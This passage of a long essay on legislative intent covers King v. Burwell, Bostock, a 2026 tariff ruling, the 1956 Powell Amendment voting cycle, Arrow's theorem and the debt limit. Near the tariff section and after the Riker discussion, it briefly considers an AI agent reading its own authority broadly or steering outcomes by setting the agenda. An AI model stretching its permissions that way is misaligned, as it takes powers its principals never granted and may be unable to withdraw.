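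Scalia was also unpersuaded that Congress would never have risked a death spiral. He pointed out that the same Act had created a long-term care programme that had to accept everyone, without requiring anyone to join or offering subsidies, and that Congress repealed it before it took effect. Roberts replied that he could infer little about the Act's main reforms from a risk Congress would run in a minor programme.

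Scalia wanted Congress to repair any flaw in the law, because Americans are governed by "the terms of our laws, not by the unenacted will of ...". But in 2012, when he and three other justices argued for striking down the whole Act, they wrote that without federal subsidies the exchanges would not operate as Congress intended. Roberts quoted that sentence against him. Scalia could consistently hold that Congress had intended one thing and enacted another, but the quotation weakens his suggestion that Congress had limited the credits on purpose.

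### Reasonable legislators and hard bargains

Henry Hart and Albert Sacks, two Harvard law professors, gave purposivism its classic form in teaching materials they circulated in 1958. They told judges to decide what purpose to attribute to a statute and then interpret the disputed words to carry out that purpose as well as possible. Judges should presume that the legislature consisted of "reasonable persons pursuing reasonable purposes reasonably" unless the contrary was unmistakable. But Hart and Sacks also said that a court must not give words a meaning they will not bear.

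Roberts's opinion follows this procedure closely, and the dispute is over whether "established by the State" can mean what he took it to mean. The main argument for considering a legislature's purpose is that legislators cannot foresee every case and sometimes write badly. A reader who ignores what they were plainly trying to do treats every drafting mistake as a command, and an agent who read his principal's instructions that way would be fired even if he felt obedient.

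Lawrence Solan, a law professor who drew on linguistics and psychology, preferred actual intent to the presumed intent of Hart and Sacks. In *Private Language, Public Laws*, Solan (2005) argued that people routinely attribute the intent of a few members to a whole group, if the group accepts the role those few play. On this view, Congress lets small groups work out the details of its bills. Doerfler replies that members have made no such agreement. Solan also proposed asking anyone who claims that intent is irrelevant whether they would openly say they are willing to thwart what the legislature wanted. He expected few to agree. Scalia came close when he wrote that a Congress that enacts something other than what it intended should amend the law.

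Why would anyone accept that? The best answer comes from Frank Easterbrook, a federal judge and law professor, and John Manning, the Harvard professor who doubted that surveys of staff could settle what counts as Congress's decision. Easterbrook argued in a 1983 article that many statutes are bargains. The parties agree on how far to go as well as on the direction, and a judge who carries the law further in that direction gives one side something it failed to win. (He also used the mathematics of voting to doubt that a legislature has a coherent aim at all, an argument that belongs with the Powell Amendment.)

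Manning based a similar argument on the Constitution's rules for making law. A bill must get through two chambers and past the president, and the Senate's own rules let 41 of its 100 members block most bills. These hurdles allow a minority to demand concessions in return for its support, which may include a limit that looks arbitrary to outsiders and that no participant will ever explain. A judge who removes that limit because a reasonable legislature would not have wanted it may be removing a term the bill needed to pass. Manning accepts that purposivists consider text and that textualists read words in context. In his account, they differ over which context should take priority when evidence about how people use words conflicts with evidence about policy.

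The exchanges were part of the compromise that produced the Affordable Care Act. The House had wanted a national exchange, while the Senate bill relied on the states. The Senate bill passed in December 2009 with exactly the 60 votes it needed. Democrats lost one of those seats the next month, so the House had to accept the Senate's text, and a follow-up bill could change little beyond budget matters. The drafters never had the usual chance to reconcile the two versions and clean up the text.

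This history helps both sides, because every word of the Senate's text might have been needed to win somebody's vote, but a mistake could also have survived. Roberts attributed the bad drafting to the hurried procedure, noting that the Act contains three different sections numbered 1563. Scalia answered that a law binds a court just as firmly even if it was passed with no deliberation at all.

### Which purpose?

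Hart and Sacks's method requires judges to identify a statute's purpose, and the judges in *King* could choose among several. The more narrowly they described the purpose, the less they could use it to correct the statute's words. Roberts wrote that Congress had passed the Act "to improve health insurance markets, not to destroy them", which supports offering the credits in every state. The purpose could equally be to improve insurance markets through state-run exchanges, in which case it makes sense to reward states that build one. More narrowly still, the purpose of section 36B might be to subsidise insurance bought on state-run exchanges, which just restates the disputed phrase as an aim.

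The challengers argued that Congress had deliberately withheld tax credits from residents of states without their own exchanges, to press those states into building them, and had believed it was offering "a deal they would not refuse". This was plausible. The same Act had threatened states with the loss of all their federal money for Medicaid, the health programme for the poor, unless they expanded it. Scalia noted that a neighbouring tax credit already depended on whether a taxpayer's state met certain requirements. Running an exchange was also a burden, and states had less reason to take it on if their residents would get the credits anyway.

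Scalia added that Roberts's fears were partly self-defeating. If losing the credits would wreck a state's insurance market, the state would surely build an exchange to get them back, and the Act would then achieve both of its aims. Jonathan Gruber, an economist who advised on the law, had even told an audience in 2012 that people in states without their own exchange would not get credits. He later called the remark a mistake.

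Roberts thought the federal fallback refuted this theory, since Congress had expressly provided for states that refused the deal. But as Scalia replied, the fallback shows only that Congress expected some states to refuse, not that it expected many to.

Better evidence came from outside the text. A threat to withhold credits could work only if the states knew about it, and Congress did not clearly warn them while they were deciding whether to build exchanges. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills, had assumed that credits would be available in every state. Its director wrote in 2012 that the possibility of limiting them had not come up in its discussions with congressional staff. Ben Nelson, the Nebraska senator who had been among the strongest opponents of a national exchange, later wrote that he had always believed the credits would be available in all 50 states.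 In May 2015 Robert Pear of the *New York Times* reported that people from both parties who had worked on the law remembered the phrase as a drafting error, left over from an earlier version.

Recollections gathered five years later, when the law was in danger, deserve some suspicion. The Congressional Budget Office's estimates are stronger evidence because they predate the litigation. Together, the evidence makes it likely that most supporters of the bill expected tax credits to be available in every state, and that nobody negotiated to limit them to states that ran their own exchanges. A textualist can accept all of this and still side with Scalia, arguing that courts can't be trusted to investigate legislators' expectations case by case and that members voted for the statute's words.

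For a purposivist, the evidence settles this case but not the general problem. Hart and Sacks supply no rule for how broadly to state a purpose. One reasonable rule would be to prefer the purpose that explains most of the statute. Roberts's account explains the calculators, the fallback and the rules on insurers, while the challengers' account explains the disputed phrase and the grants that helped states build exchanges. On that test Roberts does better, but someone still has to decide how much each provision should count. (A later proposal turns this weighing into a statistical model.)

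His reading also depended on an economic forecast that has held up only in part. Congress cut the penalty for going without insurance to zero starting in 2019, and the markets did not collapse. The credits, which limit what many customers pay no matter how high premiums rise, turned out to matter more than the requirement to buy insurance.

Scalia would have left it to Congress to fix the phrase. By 2015 Republicans controlled both chambers and had voted many times to repeal the Act, so his remedy would have let opponents of the 2010 law decide what became of it. That may be how democracy should work, but it replaces the wishes of the legislature that passed the law with those of the current one.

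### Textualists disagree about the same words

Textualism is meant to spare judges the choice among purposes, but they can face a similar choice when they interpret the text. This happened in *Bostock v. Clayton County*, which the Supreme Court decided in June 2020. Gerald Bostock, a child welfare worker in Georgia, lost his job after he joined a gay softball league. The Court had to decide whether the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate against a person "because of" that person's sex, protected him.

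Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for six justices, said it did. He asked whether changing the employee's sex would have changed the employer's decision. If an employer fires a man for being attracted to men but keeps a woman who is, the man's sex made the difference. Gorsuch accepted that few people in 1964 would have expected this result, but he thought their expectations could not limit clear words. Dworkin reasoned in much the same way about the minks.

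The dissenters called themselves textualists too. Alito, joined by Thomas, argued that the words meant what ordinary people took them to mean in 1964, when discrimination because of sex meant treating women worse than men or men worse than women. He compared the majority opinion to a pirate ship flying a textualist flag. Justice Brett Kavanaugh accused the majority of confusing literal meaning with ordinary meaning. He pointed out that a pram is literally a vehicle, but no good judge would read a ban on vehicles in the park to cover one.

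The justices who wrote the three opinions all claimed to follow the enacted words, and none relied on legislative history. They disagreed about whether to build the meaning up from each word or take it from the whole phrase, and about whether an application familiar in 1964 was part of the meaning or an example of it. Judges cannot settle those questions with a dictionary. The disagreement does not refute textualism, because judges who share a method can still reach different answers, as purposivists also do. But it weakens the claim that textualism leaves judges much less room for their own views, especially since the judges in *Bostock* had a short phrase, simple facts and a common method, and still divided.

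### What drafters know about the canons

Textualists often rely on canons of construction. Some judges defend these canons as a shared code, since Congress can draft accordingly if it knows how courts will read a statute. Two law professors, Abbe Gluck and Lisa Bressman, tested this in the survey Manning was responding to, which covered 137 congressional drafters from both parties and both chambers. They published the results in the *Stanford Law Review* in 2013 and 2014.

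More than four in five of the drafters knew by name the doctrine that courts defer to agencies on ambiguous statutes, but many had never heard the Latin names of the canons about lists. Most still agreed with the idea behind those canons, that the items in a list help explain one another. More than half said drafters rarely or never use dictionaries.

The drafters knew of other canons but disregarded them. Courts presume that each word in a statute adds something, and Scalia relied on a strong version of this presumption in *King*. The drafters said that they often repeat themselves on purpose, to cover everything or because a senator or lobbyist wants to see a particular word. They did try to use terms consistently within a statute, but this was difficult when several committees wrote different parts of a large bill, as happened with the Affordable Care Act.

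These answers support Roberts on redundancy. They weaken Scalia's point about the contrast between "Exchange" and "Exchange established by the State" but do not refute it, since drafters were at least trying to be consistent. The survey is limited because its respondents were staff, and they were describing their own habits, which people tend to do generously.

Amy Coney Barrett, then a law professor, offered a more basic textualist reply in 2017. She argued that textualists read a statute as an ordinary outsider would, so the habits of congressional insiders are irrelevant. Her argument supports canons that describe how people in general use language, but not a canon whose only defence is that Congress knows about it.

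### The tariff ruling of 2026

Barrett had joined the Supreme Court by the time it decided its largest recent dispute about presumed intent, *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. On 20 February 2026, the justices ruled six to three that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 does not let the president impose tariffs. The Act lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. In 2025 President Donald Trump had relied on it to tax imports from nearly every country, at one point raising the total rate on most Chinese goods to 145 per cent.

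Six justices agreed, in an opinion by Roberts, that "regulate" does not ordinarily include taxing. The Securities and Exchange Commission may regulate the trading of securities, for instance, but cannot tax it. The government could not name any other statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. When Congress delegates its tariff power, it uses words such as "duty" and sets limits. In the 1977 Act, "regulate" also applies to exports, which the Constitution forbids the government to tax.

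Kavanaugh, dissenting with Thomas and Alito, also started from the words. He argued that dictionaries defined "regulate" as to control or to adjust by rule, and that a tariff controls imports. He also cited history. President Richard Nixon had imposed a 10 per cent tariff in 1971, an appeals court had upheld it under identical words in an older statute, and Congress reused those words two years after the court's decision. He found it odd that the majority's reading let a president block every import from China but not impose even a one-dollar tariff on any of them. Roberts answered that a single, limited decision by a lower court had not settled the meaning of the phrase, and that a tax differs in kind from a ban.

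The six justices in the majority split over how much to presume about what Congress wanted. Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett relied on the major questions doctrine, under which officials who claim a power of vast economic and political significance must show that Congress clearly granted it. Roberts cited *King* as one of the doctrine's earlier cases. He based the doctrine partly on the separation of powers and partly on "a practical understanding of legislative intent". Gluck and Bressman's survey of drafters gives some support to the second reason, since more than 60 per cent said they expected Congress, not agencies, to resolve questions of that size.

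Kagan, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, saw no need for the doctrine. She counted nine verbs and eleven objects in the key provision, which combine into 99 powers. Apart from the power in dispute, she found none that involved raising revenue. Gorsuch complained that she had read equally broad words generously in earlier cases, such as one about cancelling student debt. Kagan replied that she was using her usual method on a different statute.

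Jackson relied on the legislative record more than anyone else. She thought her colleagues were speculating about what Congress would have intended, even though committee reports from 1941 and 1977 described what it did intend. In those reports, the committees wrote about freezing and controlling foreign property, and never about raising money. She cited Gluck and Bressman's survey as evidence of how much lawmakers rely on such reports. Kagan mentioned the 1977 reports too, but only in a footnote, as further support for a conclusion she had already reached.

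The sharpest exchange was between Gorsuch and Barrett, who had both joined Roberts's opinion in full. They disagreed about an example Barrett had used in an earlier case. A parent hands a babysitter a credit card and tells her to make sure the children have fun, and the sitter takes them to an amusement park for two days, with a night in a hotel. Barrett thinks common sense shows the sitter has gone beyond her instructions. Gorsuch objected that roller coasters are fun, so the words do cover the trip. He thinks a separate norm, that agents need clear permission for anything extraordinary, rules it out. If one parent had left the children with the other, the same trip might have been fine.

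Barrett answered that such norms are part of the context in which any reasonable person reads. She was looking for what Scalia had called "objectified" intent, the intent such a person would gather from the text and the rest of the law. She wrote that a judge who rejects the most natural reading to protect Congress is making policy.

Their disagreement matters for any agent that must interpret its own authority. Gorsuch wrote that Congress is in "a very real sense" the principal and executive officials are its agents. He cited old cases in which courts read an agent's powers narrowly. In one from 1841, the manager of a mine could not borrow on the owners' credit without express authority, even in an emergency. The reason for caution is that the agent gains from a broad reading and the principal may be unable to undo it. A president can veto a bill that takes a power back, so Congress may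 need two-thirds of both chambers to recover one that a court has read into a vague phrase.

On this reasoning, an AI that is unsure whether it has a sweeping power should ask before using it, even if it thinks its principal would probably agree. Barrett's approach would let the AI go ahead when permission is the most natural reading in context. Kavanaugh thought Gorsuch's side exaggerated the danger, because Congress can also restrain a president by refusing to fund the officials who carry out the policy.

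## The Powell Amendment: majority votes that run in a circle

The judges in *King* and the tariff case disagreed about how to find out what Congress wanted, but nearly all of them wrote as though it had wanted something. The mathematics of voting gives a reason to doubt that. One majority can prefer bill A to bill B, another can prefer B to C, and a third can prefer C to A. Political scientists call this pattern a majority cycle. Even if each member's preferences are consistent, the chamber as a whole has no favourite, because each bill loses to one of the others. The most famous example from Congress concerns a bill to build schools.

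### The votes of 5 July 1956

American schools in the mid-1950s were badly overcrowded. A Democratic bill, H.R. 7535, offered $1.6 billion over four years to help build 300,000 classrooms, by Time magazine's estimate. In 1954, the Supreme Court had held in *Brown v. Board of Education* that segregated public schools were unconstitutional, and southern states were resisting the decision. Adam Clayton Powell Jr., a Democrat from Harlem and one of three Black members of the House, proposed an amendment to deny the money to any state that did not comply with the Court's rulings.

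The Harvard Crimson's *The Powell Amendment*, an editorial from that March, warned that the bill was close to failing and argued that the need for schools should come before enforcing *Brown* through Congress. William Dawson of Chicago, another of the three Black members, opposed the amendment because he feared it would defeat the bill.

The House adopted the amendment by 225 votes to 192, according to *84th Congress > House > Vote 122*, a page in Voteview's database of congressional votes. Later the same day it rejected the amended bill by 224 to 194. Nearly a hundred members, almost all of them Republicans, voted for the amendment and then against the bill.

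### A circle with three groups

William Riker, a political scientist at the University of Rochester, made these votes famous. According to Academe Blog's *Parsing the Paradoxical Nature of Politics* (2013), he divided the House into three groups. Republicans generally opposed federal aid to schools but supported integration. Northern Democrats wanted both. Southern Democrats wanted the aid because their states were poor, but they preferred no aid to aid that required integration.

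| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | No bill | Amended bill | Plain bill |
| Northern Democrats | Amended bill | Plain bill | No bill |
| Southern Democrats | Plain bill | No bill | Amended bill |

Suppose no group has a majority alone but any two do. The amended bill beats the plain bill, because Republicans and northern Democrats both prefer it. The plain bill beats passing nothing, because all the Democrats vote for it. Passing nothing beats the amended bill, because Republicans and southern Democrats both prefer it. No reward function could reproduce these results, because each option would need a higher score than the one it beats, and the three beat each other in a circle.

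The order of the votes then decides the winner. If the House first chooses between the plain and amended bills, the amended bill wins and then loses to no bill. If it first chooses between the plain bill and no bill, the plain bill wins and then loses to the amended one. If it first chooses between the amended bill and no bill, the amended bill loses to no bill, which then loses to the plain bill. In each case, the option that enters the voting last wins, although nobody has changed their mind.

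The House always votes on amendments before it votes on the bill, so the option of doing nothing always comes last. If Riker was right about the preferences, this ordinary procedure defeated the school bill.

Northern Democrats could still have saved the bill by voting against the amendment. That would have kept the plain bill, their second choice, and avoided their last. Political scientists call this sophisticated voting, as opposed to sincere voting, in which members back the option they prefer. Riker later argued that northern Democrats didn't do this because their voters would not have understood. A northern member would have had to explain the tactic to people who saw only a vote against desegregation.

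### Whether there was a cycle

The roll calls do not prove that any of this happened. They fit at least three accounts of what members wanted, and each account implies something different about the will of the House.

The first is the cycle in the table. The second, which Riker also considered, is that Republicans disliked the amended bill most of all but voted for the amendment because they expected it to kill the bill. In that case, Republicans and southern Democrats together preferred the plain bill to the amended one, and all the Democrats preferred it to no bill. The plain bill was then the majority's real choice, and Republicans defeated it by voting against their real preferences on the amendment.

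In the third account, enough southern Democrats would also have voted against the plain bill to defeat it, perhaps because they feared that federal money would bring federal control. A majority would then have preferred no bill to either version, so the House got what it wanted and the amendment made no difference. In 1990, Keith Krehbiel and Douglas Rivers questioned whether the southerners supported the bill, as did John Gilmour in 2001, in an article titled as an obituary for the cycle.

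The House never voted on the plain bill against no bill, because the amendment passed first. A person or machine with only the roll calls from 5 July therefore could not tell whether the House had no favourite, wanted the bill, or didn't want it.

Some of the missing evidence later turned up in party archives. Before an important vote, a party's whips privately ask its members how they expect to vote and sort the answers from "yes" and "leaning yes" down to "no". *Growing the Vote* (Evans 2011) describes how much of this material survives in the papers of former leaders. In 2003, Evans and several colleagues reported the count for the school bill. According to Finocchiaro and Jenkins, in *In Search of Killer Amendments in the Modern Congress*, it listed enough southern Democrats as "yes" or "leaning yes" for the bill to pass easily without the amendment. Evans and his colleagues concluded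 that Riker had been right about the cycle.

That conclusion is slightly too strong. The count is good evidence against the third account, because members gave their answers in private and before the vote. But it covered only Democrats, and Evans found records for the House's minority party only from the 1970s and from 1989 to 1993. The count therefore does not show whether Republicans sincerely preferred the amended bill to the plain one, as a cycle requires, or were bluffing.

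The House considered the same question again in 1957. Mackie (2003) points out in *Assuming irrational actors* that legislators who had failed to vote strategically against a desegregation amendment in 1956 did so this time. If their voters had really prevented them from voting strategically, as Riker claimed, this should have been impossible. Riker's defenders could answer that members who had just watched a school bill die had a better excuse to give at home. Even so, the change shows that the constraint was weaker than Riker claimed.

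According to the Clarence Mitchell Papers' chronology *1957-1960 Congressional Action on Civil Rights Legislation*, the House voted the amendment down, then killed the bill anyway, 208 to 203, by striking out the clause that would have made it law. The vote suggests that support for school aid without the amendment was fragile, but a five-vote margin in a newly elected House is weak evidence of what would have happened a year earlier.

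The three options simplify the choice members faced. Between the two main votes in 1956, members also rejected a motion to substitute the Eisenhower administration's school programme, by 262 to 158 (Voteview's *84th Congress > House > Vote 123*). Some Republicans evidently wanted a different kind of federal aid, and Riker's table has no category for them.

A majority of the House probably would have passed the bill without the amendment in 1956, but nobody has shown whether majority preferences formed a true cycle or the bill's opponents outmanoeuvred its supporters.

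Even if this was a true cycle, such episodes seem to be rare. Finocchiaro and Jenkins looked for "killer amendments", which turn a bill with majority support into one without it. Between 1953 and 2004 the House defeated 134 measures on a recorded final vote, but it had first adopted an amendment by recorded vote in only 26 of those cases. They used members' voting histories to place them on a two-dimensional map, then checked whether each pair of amendment and final votes split the House along different lines. They rated only the Powell Amendment a "likely" killer, with seven other bills as possible cases. After studying the history of those cases, they counted five apparent killers. They could not detect bills that leaders kept off the floor for fear of such an amendment, so the true number of cycles could be higher.

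### What Arrow and McKelvey proved

The doubt about collective intent does not depend on Powell. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem affects every method of combining rankings, majority voting included. He considered rules that take each member's complete ranking of the options and produce a ranking for the group. The group's ranking must be consistent, so if it places A above B and B above C, it must place A above C. With at least two members and three options, no rule can do this while meeting all of these conditions:

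- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- If every member prefers A to B, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how members rank those two, and not on where they place C.
- No single member is a dictator whose preferences always become the group's.

Majority voting between pairs meets all four conditions, but it sometimes produces a circle instead of a ranking. A points system, with two points for a first choice and one for a second, avoids circles but breaks the third condition. A member who moves "no bill" up or down the list can change whether the group prefers the plain bill or the amended one. (In the table above, if the groups were equal in size, all three options would tie.)

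Arrow's theorem shows that every rule fails for at least one combination of preferences, but not how often failures occur. *Lost in Translation*, a 2005 article on legislative intent by Lupia and McCubbins, makes that limit its main objection to legal writers who cite Arrow as proof that majorities are incoherent.

How often majority votes cycle depends on what members want. Three members can rank three options in 216 combinations, and 12 of these, about 6 per cent, produce a majority cycle. In a large legislature whose members ranked the options at random, the figure would be about 9 per cent with three options and about 25 per cent with five. Real legislators do not rank bills at random. If all members judge the options on a single scale from left to right, and each prefers options closer to their own position, there is no cycle and the option closest to the middle member wins. Daniel Farber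 and Philip Frickey, two law professors whose work Tan summarises, used this result to defend legislative intent, arguing that most votes in Congress fit such a scale.

The three groups in Riker's table cannot all have ranked the options along a single scale. On such a scale, the middle option is never anyone's last choice, but each of the three options is the last choice of one group. The division over race did not match the usual division over federal spending, so members were judging the options on two scales at once.

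In 1976 the political scientist Richard McKelvey studied majority votes on policies that differ on two or more scales. He represented policies as points in a space and assumed that each member prefers whichever point is nearer to their own ideal. He showed that someone who controls the agenda can use a series of votes to move from any point to any other, even one that every member likes less than the starting point. The exception is when one point beats all the others, which requires an unusually symmetrical arrangement of members' ideals.

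An example with money shows how this can happen. Suppose three members share a school fund of $90 million, and each cares only about their own district. An official who sets the agenda proposes three changes in turn.

| Proposal ($ million) | East | West | North | Who votes for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30 | 30 | 30 | |
| First change | 31 | 31 | 0 | East and West |
| Second change | 32 | 0 | 1 | East and North |
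| Third change | 0 | 1 | 2 | West and North |

Each change wins by two votes to one, but all three districts end up far worse off than they started, and $87 million is left unspent. The trick works because members compare only the two options in front of them. Members who foresaw the final outcome would reject the first change.

### From cycles to textualism

Kenneth Shepsle drew the lesson for lawyers in a 1992 article, arguing that Congress is a "they", not an "it". Majority rule cannot guarantee a coherent choice, so a bill may pass because of the order of the votes, and the same members might have passed a different law if the order had been different. He called legislative intent an "internally inconsistent, self-contradictory expression". He also argued, in an objection closer to Radin's that needs no mathematics, that members vote yes for many reasons, including personal taste, conviction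 and what they think their constituents want. It is unclear which of these should count.

Easterbrook had already applied the theory to reading statutes in his 1983 article, where he argued that no hidden design lies behind a legislature's outcomes. Members trade votes, and whoever controls the agenda decides which proposals come up and in what order. A judge who asks what Congress would have done about a question it never considered must therefore guess the result of an imaginary vote, without knowing which other proposals would have come up or when. Easterbrook concluded that judges should not extend a statute to matters its text does not settle, unless the statute gives the courts power to develop the law.

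This is a serious objection to the common method of finding intent by asking what a legislature would have done had it foreseen the case. Burger refused in *Hill* to guess what Congress would have done had it foreseen a nearly finished dam, and Easterbrook's argument is a better reason for refusing than the one Burger gave. In 1973 the members could have exempted Tellico, exempted every half-built project, created a committee to decide, or dropped the bill. With that many options, even a perfect record of what each member wanted might not determine which one Congress would have chosen.

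The objection is weaker when a judge has only two options to compare, because a cycle needs at least three. Suppose the question in *King* is whether most members who voted for the 2010 Act preferred tax credits in every state or only in states with their own exchanges. One side had more supporters unless those members were evenly split. Judges may have trouble discovering which side, and may have no right to act on it, but Arrow's theorem does not make the question meaningless.

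Cycles also don't justify textualism by themselves. If the agenda determined which bill passed, it also determined which words passed, so the text is as much an accident of procedure as any intention behind it. Textualists can answer, as Manning does, that Congress enacted those words through the Constitution's procedure, but that argument doesn't depend on cycles.

The law professor Adrian Vermeule applied Shepsle's slogan to the courts in *The Judiciary Is a They, Not an It* (Vermeule 2005). He argues that theorists who stress the divisions within Congress still advise judges as if the judiciary were one person. Federal judges also sit in groups, vote and disagree, as they did in *Bostock* and the tariff case. A method that would work well if every judge used it may work badly when only some do. Vermeule thinks theory can still help courts, but only with modest, gradual advice.

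Tan extends the comparison to elections. People speak of the voters choosing a government, although elections combine preferences by rules that Arrow's theorem covers. In a passage Tan quotes, Arrow wrote that because the failure is "universal, it does not serve as a sharp distinction" between institutions. A lawyer who uses Arrow's theorem only against legislative intent is therefore being selective, but isn't necessarily wrong. A sceptic could consistently reject the idea of a popular will too, as Riker did. He thought that elections could not reveal one and that their value lay in letting voters remove officials.

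### Committees, rules and the cost of another vote

Most laws last for years, even though Congress ought to reverse itself constantly if majorities can lead almost anywhere. Shepsle offered an explanation in 1979, well before he called intent an oxymoron. Congress divides its work among committees, each with its own subject, and its rules limit which amendments members can offer. These restrictions reduce the number of proposals that could upset the current policy. A bill can then be stable even though some other bill would beat it, because nobody can bring the other bill to a vote.

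The school bills show how much difference procedure can make. If the House had barred amendments in 1956, members would have voted on the plain bill against no bill, and on Riker's account the plain bill would have passed. In 1960 the House adopted a similar Powell amendment to another school construction bill by 218 to 181, according to Voteview's *86th Congress > House > Vote 136*. This time the House passed the amended bill, by 206 to 189, but the Rules Committee refused to let it go to a conference with the Senate, and the bill died.

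Riker replied that rules cannot be the ultimate source of stability, because majorities also choose the rules. Members who keep losing under one set of rules will try to replace it, so the cycle may move from policies to procedures. But changing the rules takes time, and members who dislike today's result may benefit from the same rules tomorrow.

Lupia and McCubbins tried to answer Riker without relying on rules at all. They point out that McKelvey's model makes change free. Members can hold as many votes as they like, they know exactly what each policy will do, and they never tire. Real members have little time, find it hard to persuade one another, and cannot be sure of the consequences. In one example, three legislators compare the current policy with various alternatives. As the cost of making a change rises, fewer alternatives can attract two votes, until none can. (Easterbrook made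 a similar complaint about these models in 1992, when he wrote that the literature "needs a theory of scarcity".)

Uncertainty can also break a cycle. Suppose nobody in 1956 could predict how federal officials would apply Powell's condition, and all three groups disliked the uncertainty so much that they ranked the amended bill last. Both groups of Democrats would then rank the plain bill first, and it would beat either alternative.

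Lupia and McCubbins infer that members who leave a policy alone because changing it would take too much effort share at least an intention to leave it alone. This is the least convincing part of their case, because people can put up with the same policy for opposite reasons, and a legislature can be too exhausted to act without having a view. Their argument shows that outcomes can be stable, but not that anyone agrees about what the outcomes are for. Shepsle's two positions are compatible for the same reason. Committees and rules can make a law durable, but the same members, wanting the same things, might have produced a different durable law under different committees and rules.

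The conflict over school aid ended when the available choices changed. In 1964 Congress banned racial discrimination in every programme that received federal money, which applied Powell's principle far beyond school construction. School aid without the condition was no longer an option, so opponents could no longer use the condition to split the Democrats. The following year Congress passed a large programme of federal aid to schools. By then Powell chaired the House committee responsible for education.

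### The meaning of a law that passed

Arrow and McKelvey studied how groups rank policies based on their members' preferences, but a judge reading a statute usually needs to know what the enacted rule requires. MacCallum's distinction between intended meaning and purpose is useful here, because legislators whose majority votes cycle can lack a common purpose and still intend the statute to mean the same thing.

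Riker's cycle depends on members having understood Powell's amendment in the same way, because otherwise they would not have been comparing the same three options. Southern Democrats opposed the amended bill because they knew it would deny money to segregated states, and northern Democrats supported it for the same reason. If the amended bill had passed, a judge could have said with some confidence that the House understood it to withhold money from states that defied *Brown*, but not that the House's purpose was to desegregate schools, since some members may have voted for the amendment in the hope that no school would get any money.

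Tan describes an Australian case where a majority seems to have shared a view about a law's meaning. A court had ruled that part of a migration law did not set out all the rules for giving visa applicants a fair hearing. Parliament then amended the law, and the minister said that the procedures in the Act would now apply to every visa application. Under Tan's theory, this was Parliament's intent, because the majority accepted the minister's policy when it passed the amendment. The members did not have to rank every possible migration policy, and Tan argues that they did not all need detailed knowledge of this one, since some could rely on their party's experts.

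Tan admits that this sketch is too simple. It also suits Australia better than the United States, because Australian parties are disciplined and a minister speaks for the government that commands the majority. Members of Congress, as Doerfler objected, have not agreed to let a bill's sponsor speak for them. Tan's approach is most persuasive when a change is narrow, its sponsor explains it publicly and few supporters express a different understanding.

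Judges may also be able to find a statute's meaning without finding any actual intent. Boudreau, McCubbins and Rodriguez, in *Statutory Interpretation and the Intentional(ist) Stance*, borrow an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who noted that people predict how all sorts of things will behave by treating them as rational agents with beliefs and desires. When a driver signals left, other drivers assume he means to turn left, without needing to know what he is thinking. Boudreau and her co-authors think judges can read statutes the same way, by imagining a rational author and asking what that author would have meant. Doerfler's proposal to pretend that a statute had one author is similar.

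Pretending that a legislature is a single author works better for interpreting one statute than for predicting votes. A statute is usually coherent enough to read as the work of one author, even if several groups fought over it. But a rational author would not prefer the amended school bill to the unamended one, the unamended one to no bill, and no bill to the amended one. If the 1956 cycle was real, anyone who relied on this pretence to predict the House's next vote would have predicted it wrongly.

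It therefore matters which job a legislature assigns to an official or an AI working for it. An agent told to administer the amended bill could have followed its terms without solving Riker's puzzle. An agent told to draft whichever school bill the House most wanted might have had no correct answer, and it could have determined the result itself by choosing which proposals to put forward and in what order.

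## The debt limit: three laws that cannot all be obeyed

The House defeated the 1956 school bill, so no official had to act on that day's votes. Officials are in a harder position with the federal debt limit, because the conflicting decisions are all law. Congress decides in separate statutes what the government must spend, what taxes it must collect and how much it may owe. When spending exceeds taxes by more than the government may still borrow, the president cannot obey all three.

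### Spending, taxes and the cap

Congress sets some spending through annual appropriations. Permanent statutes fix who receives benefits such as Social Security and how much they get, and the tax code also stays in force from year to year. Together with the state of the economy, these laws determine the deficit. A separate statute lets the Treasury borrow the "amounts necessary for expenditures authorized by law", and another caps the total debt.

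The best-known analysis of what happens when these laws conflict is *How to Choose the Least Unconstitutional Option*, by the law professors Neil Buchanan and Michael Dorf (2012). In their example, Congress orders a trillion dollars more spending than its taxes will raise, when the debt is only half a trillion below the cap. The president can then carry out any two of the laws but not the third.

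Reaching the debt limit is different from a government shutdown, though people often confuse the two. At the debt limit, agencies have orders to spend but no lawful way to find the money. A shutdown happens when Congress has not passed the appropriations, so agencies have no authority to spend.

Congress first enacted a version of the limit in 1917 and gave it roughly its present form in 1939. The limit is a fixed number of dollars, so the government can reach it even while the debt is shrinking relative to the economy. It also covers money that the Treasury owes to other parts of the government, mainly the Social Security trust funds.

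Congress last raised the debt limit on 4 July 2025, by $5 trillion, in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The limit is now $41.104 trillion (National Taxpayers Union, *Projecting the Debt Limit*). By the start of December 2026, the debt that counts towards it had reached $40.62 trillion and was growing by about $8 billion a day (Pringle 2026, *Congress now has 10 days to avoid the fourth shutdown*). At that pace, the government would reach the limit in about 60 days. Analysts at Bank of America expect it to do so as early as February 2027 (Ma 2026, *The U.S. will hit its debt limit sooner than expected*).

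The crisis would come months after the debt reaches the limit, because the Treasury can delay payments into federal retirement funds and take other "extraordinary measures" to keep paying its bills. *US Will Hit Debt Limit Again in Early 2027* (Rainey, 2026) reports that the Bipartisan Policy Center, a research group, expects the government to reach the limit in February or March 2027 and the measures to last another six to nine months. The group currently expects them to run out in October 2027, on what is known as the X date.

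Congress has so far always acted before a president had to choose which law to break, but the delays are expensive. As an X date approaches, investors demand higher yields on Treasury securities that mature near it, according to the GAO's *Prolonged Negotiations Increase Taxpayer Costs and Disrupt Financial Markets* (2026). In 2011 Standard & Poor's lowered the country's credit rating for the first time, and Clarke (2024) quotes the agency's complaint that the brinkmanship had made American policymaking less stable and less predictable.

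Congress may yet remove the problem by abolishing the debt limit, as President Trump wants. Representative Brendan Boyle, a Pennsylvania Democrat, saw a chance to work with him on it if Democrats won the House (Popli, 2026, *How Democrats Could Work With Trump to Eliminate the Debt Ceiling*), which they did in November.

### The least unconstitutional choice

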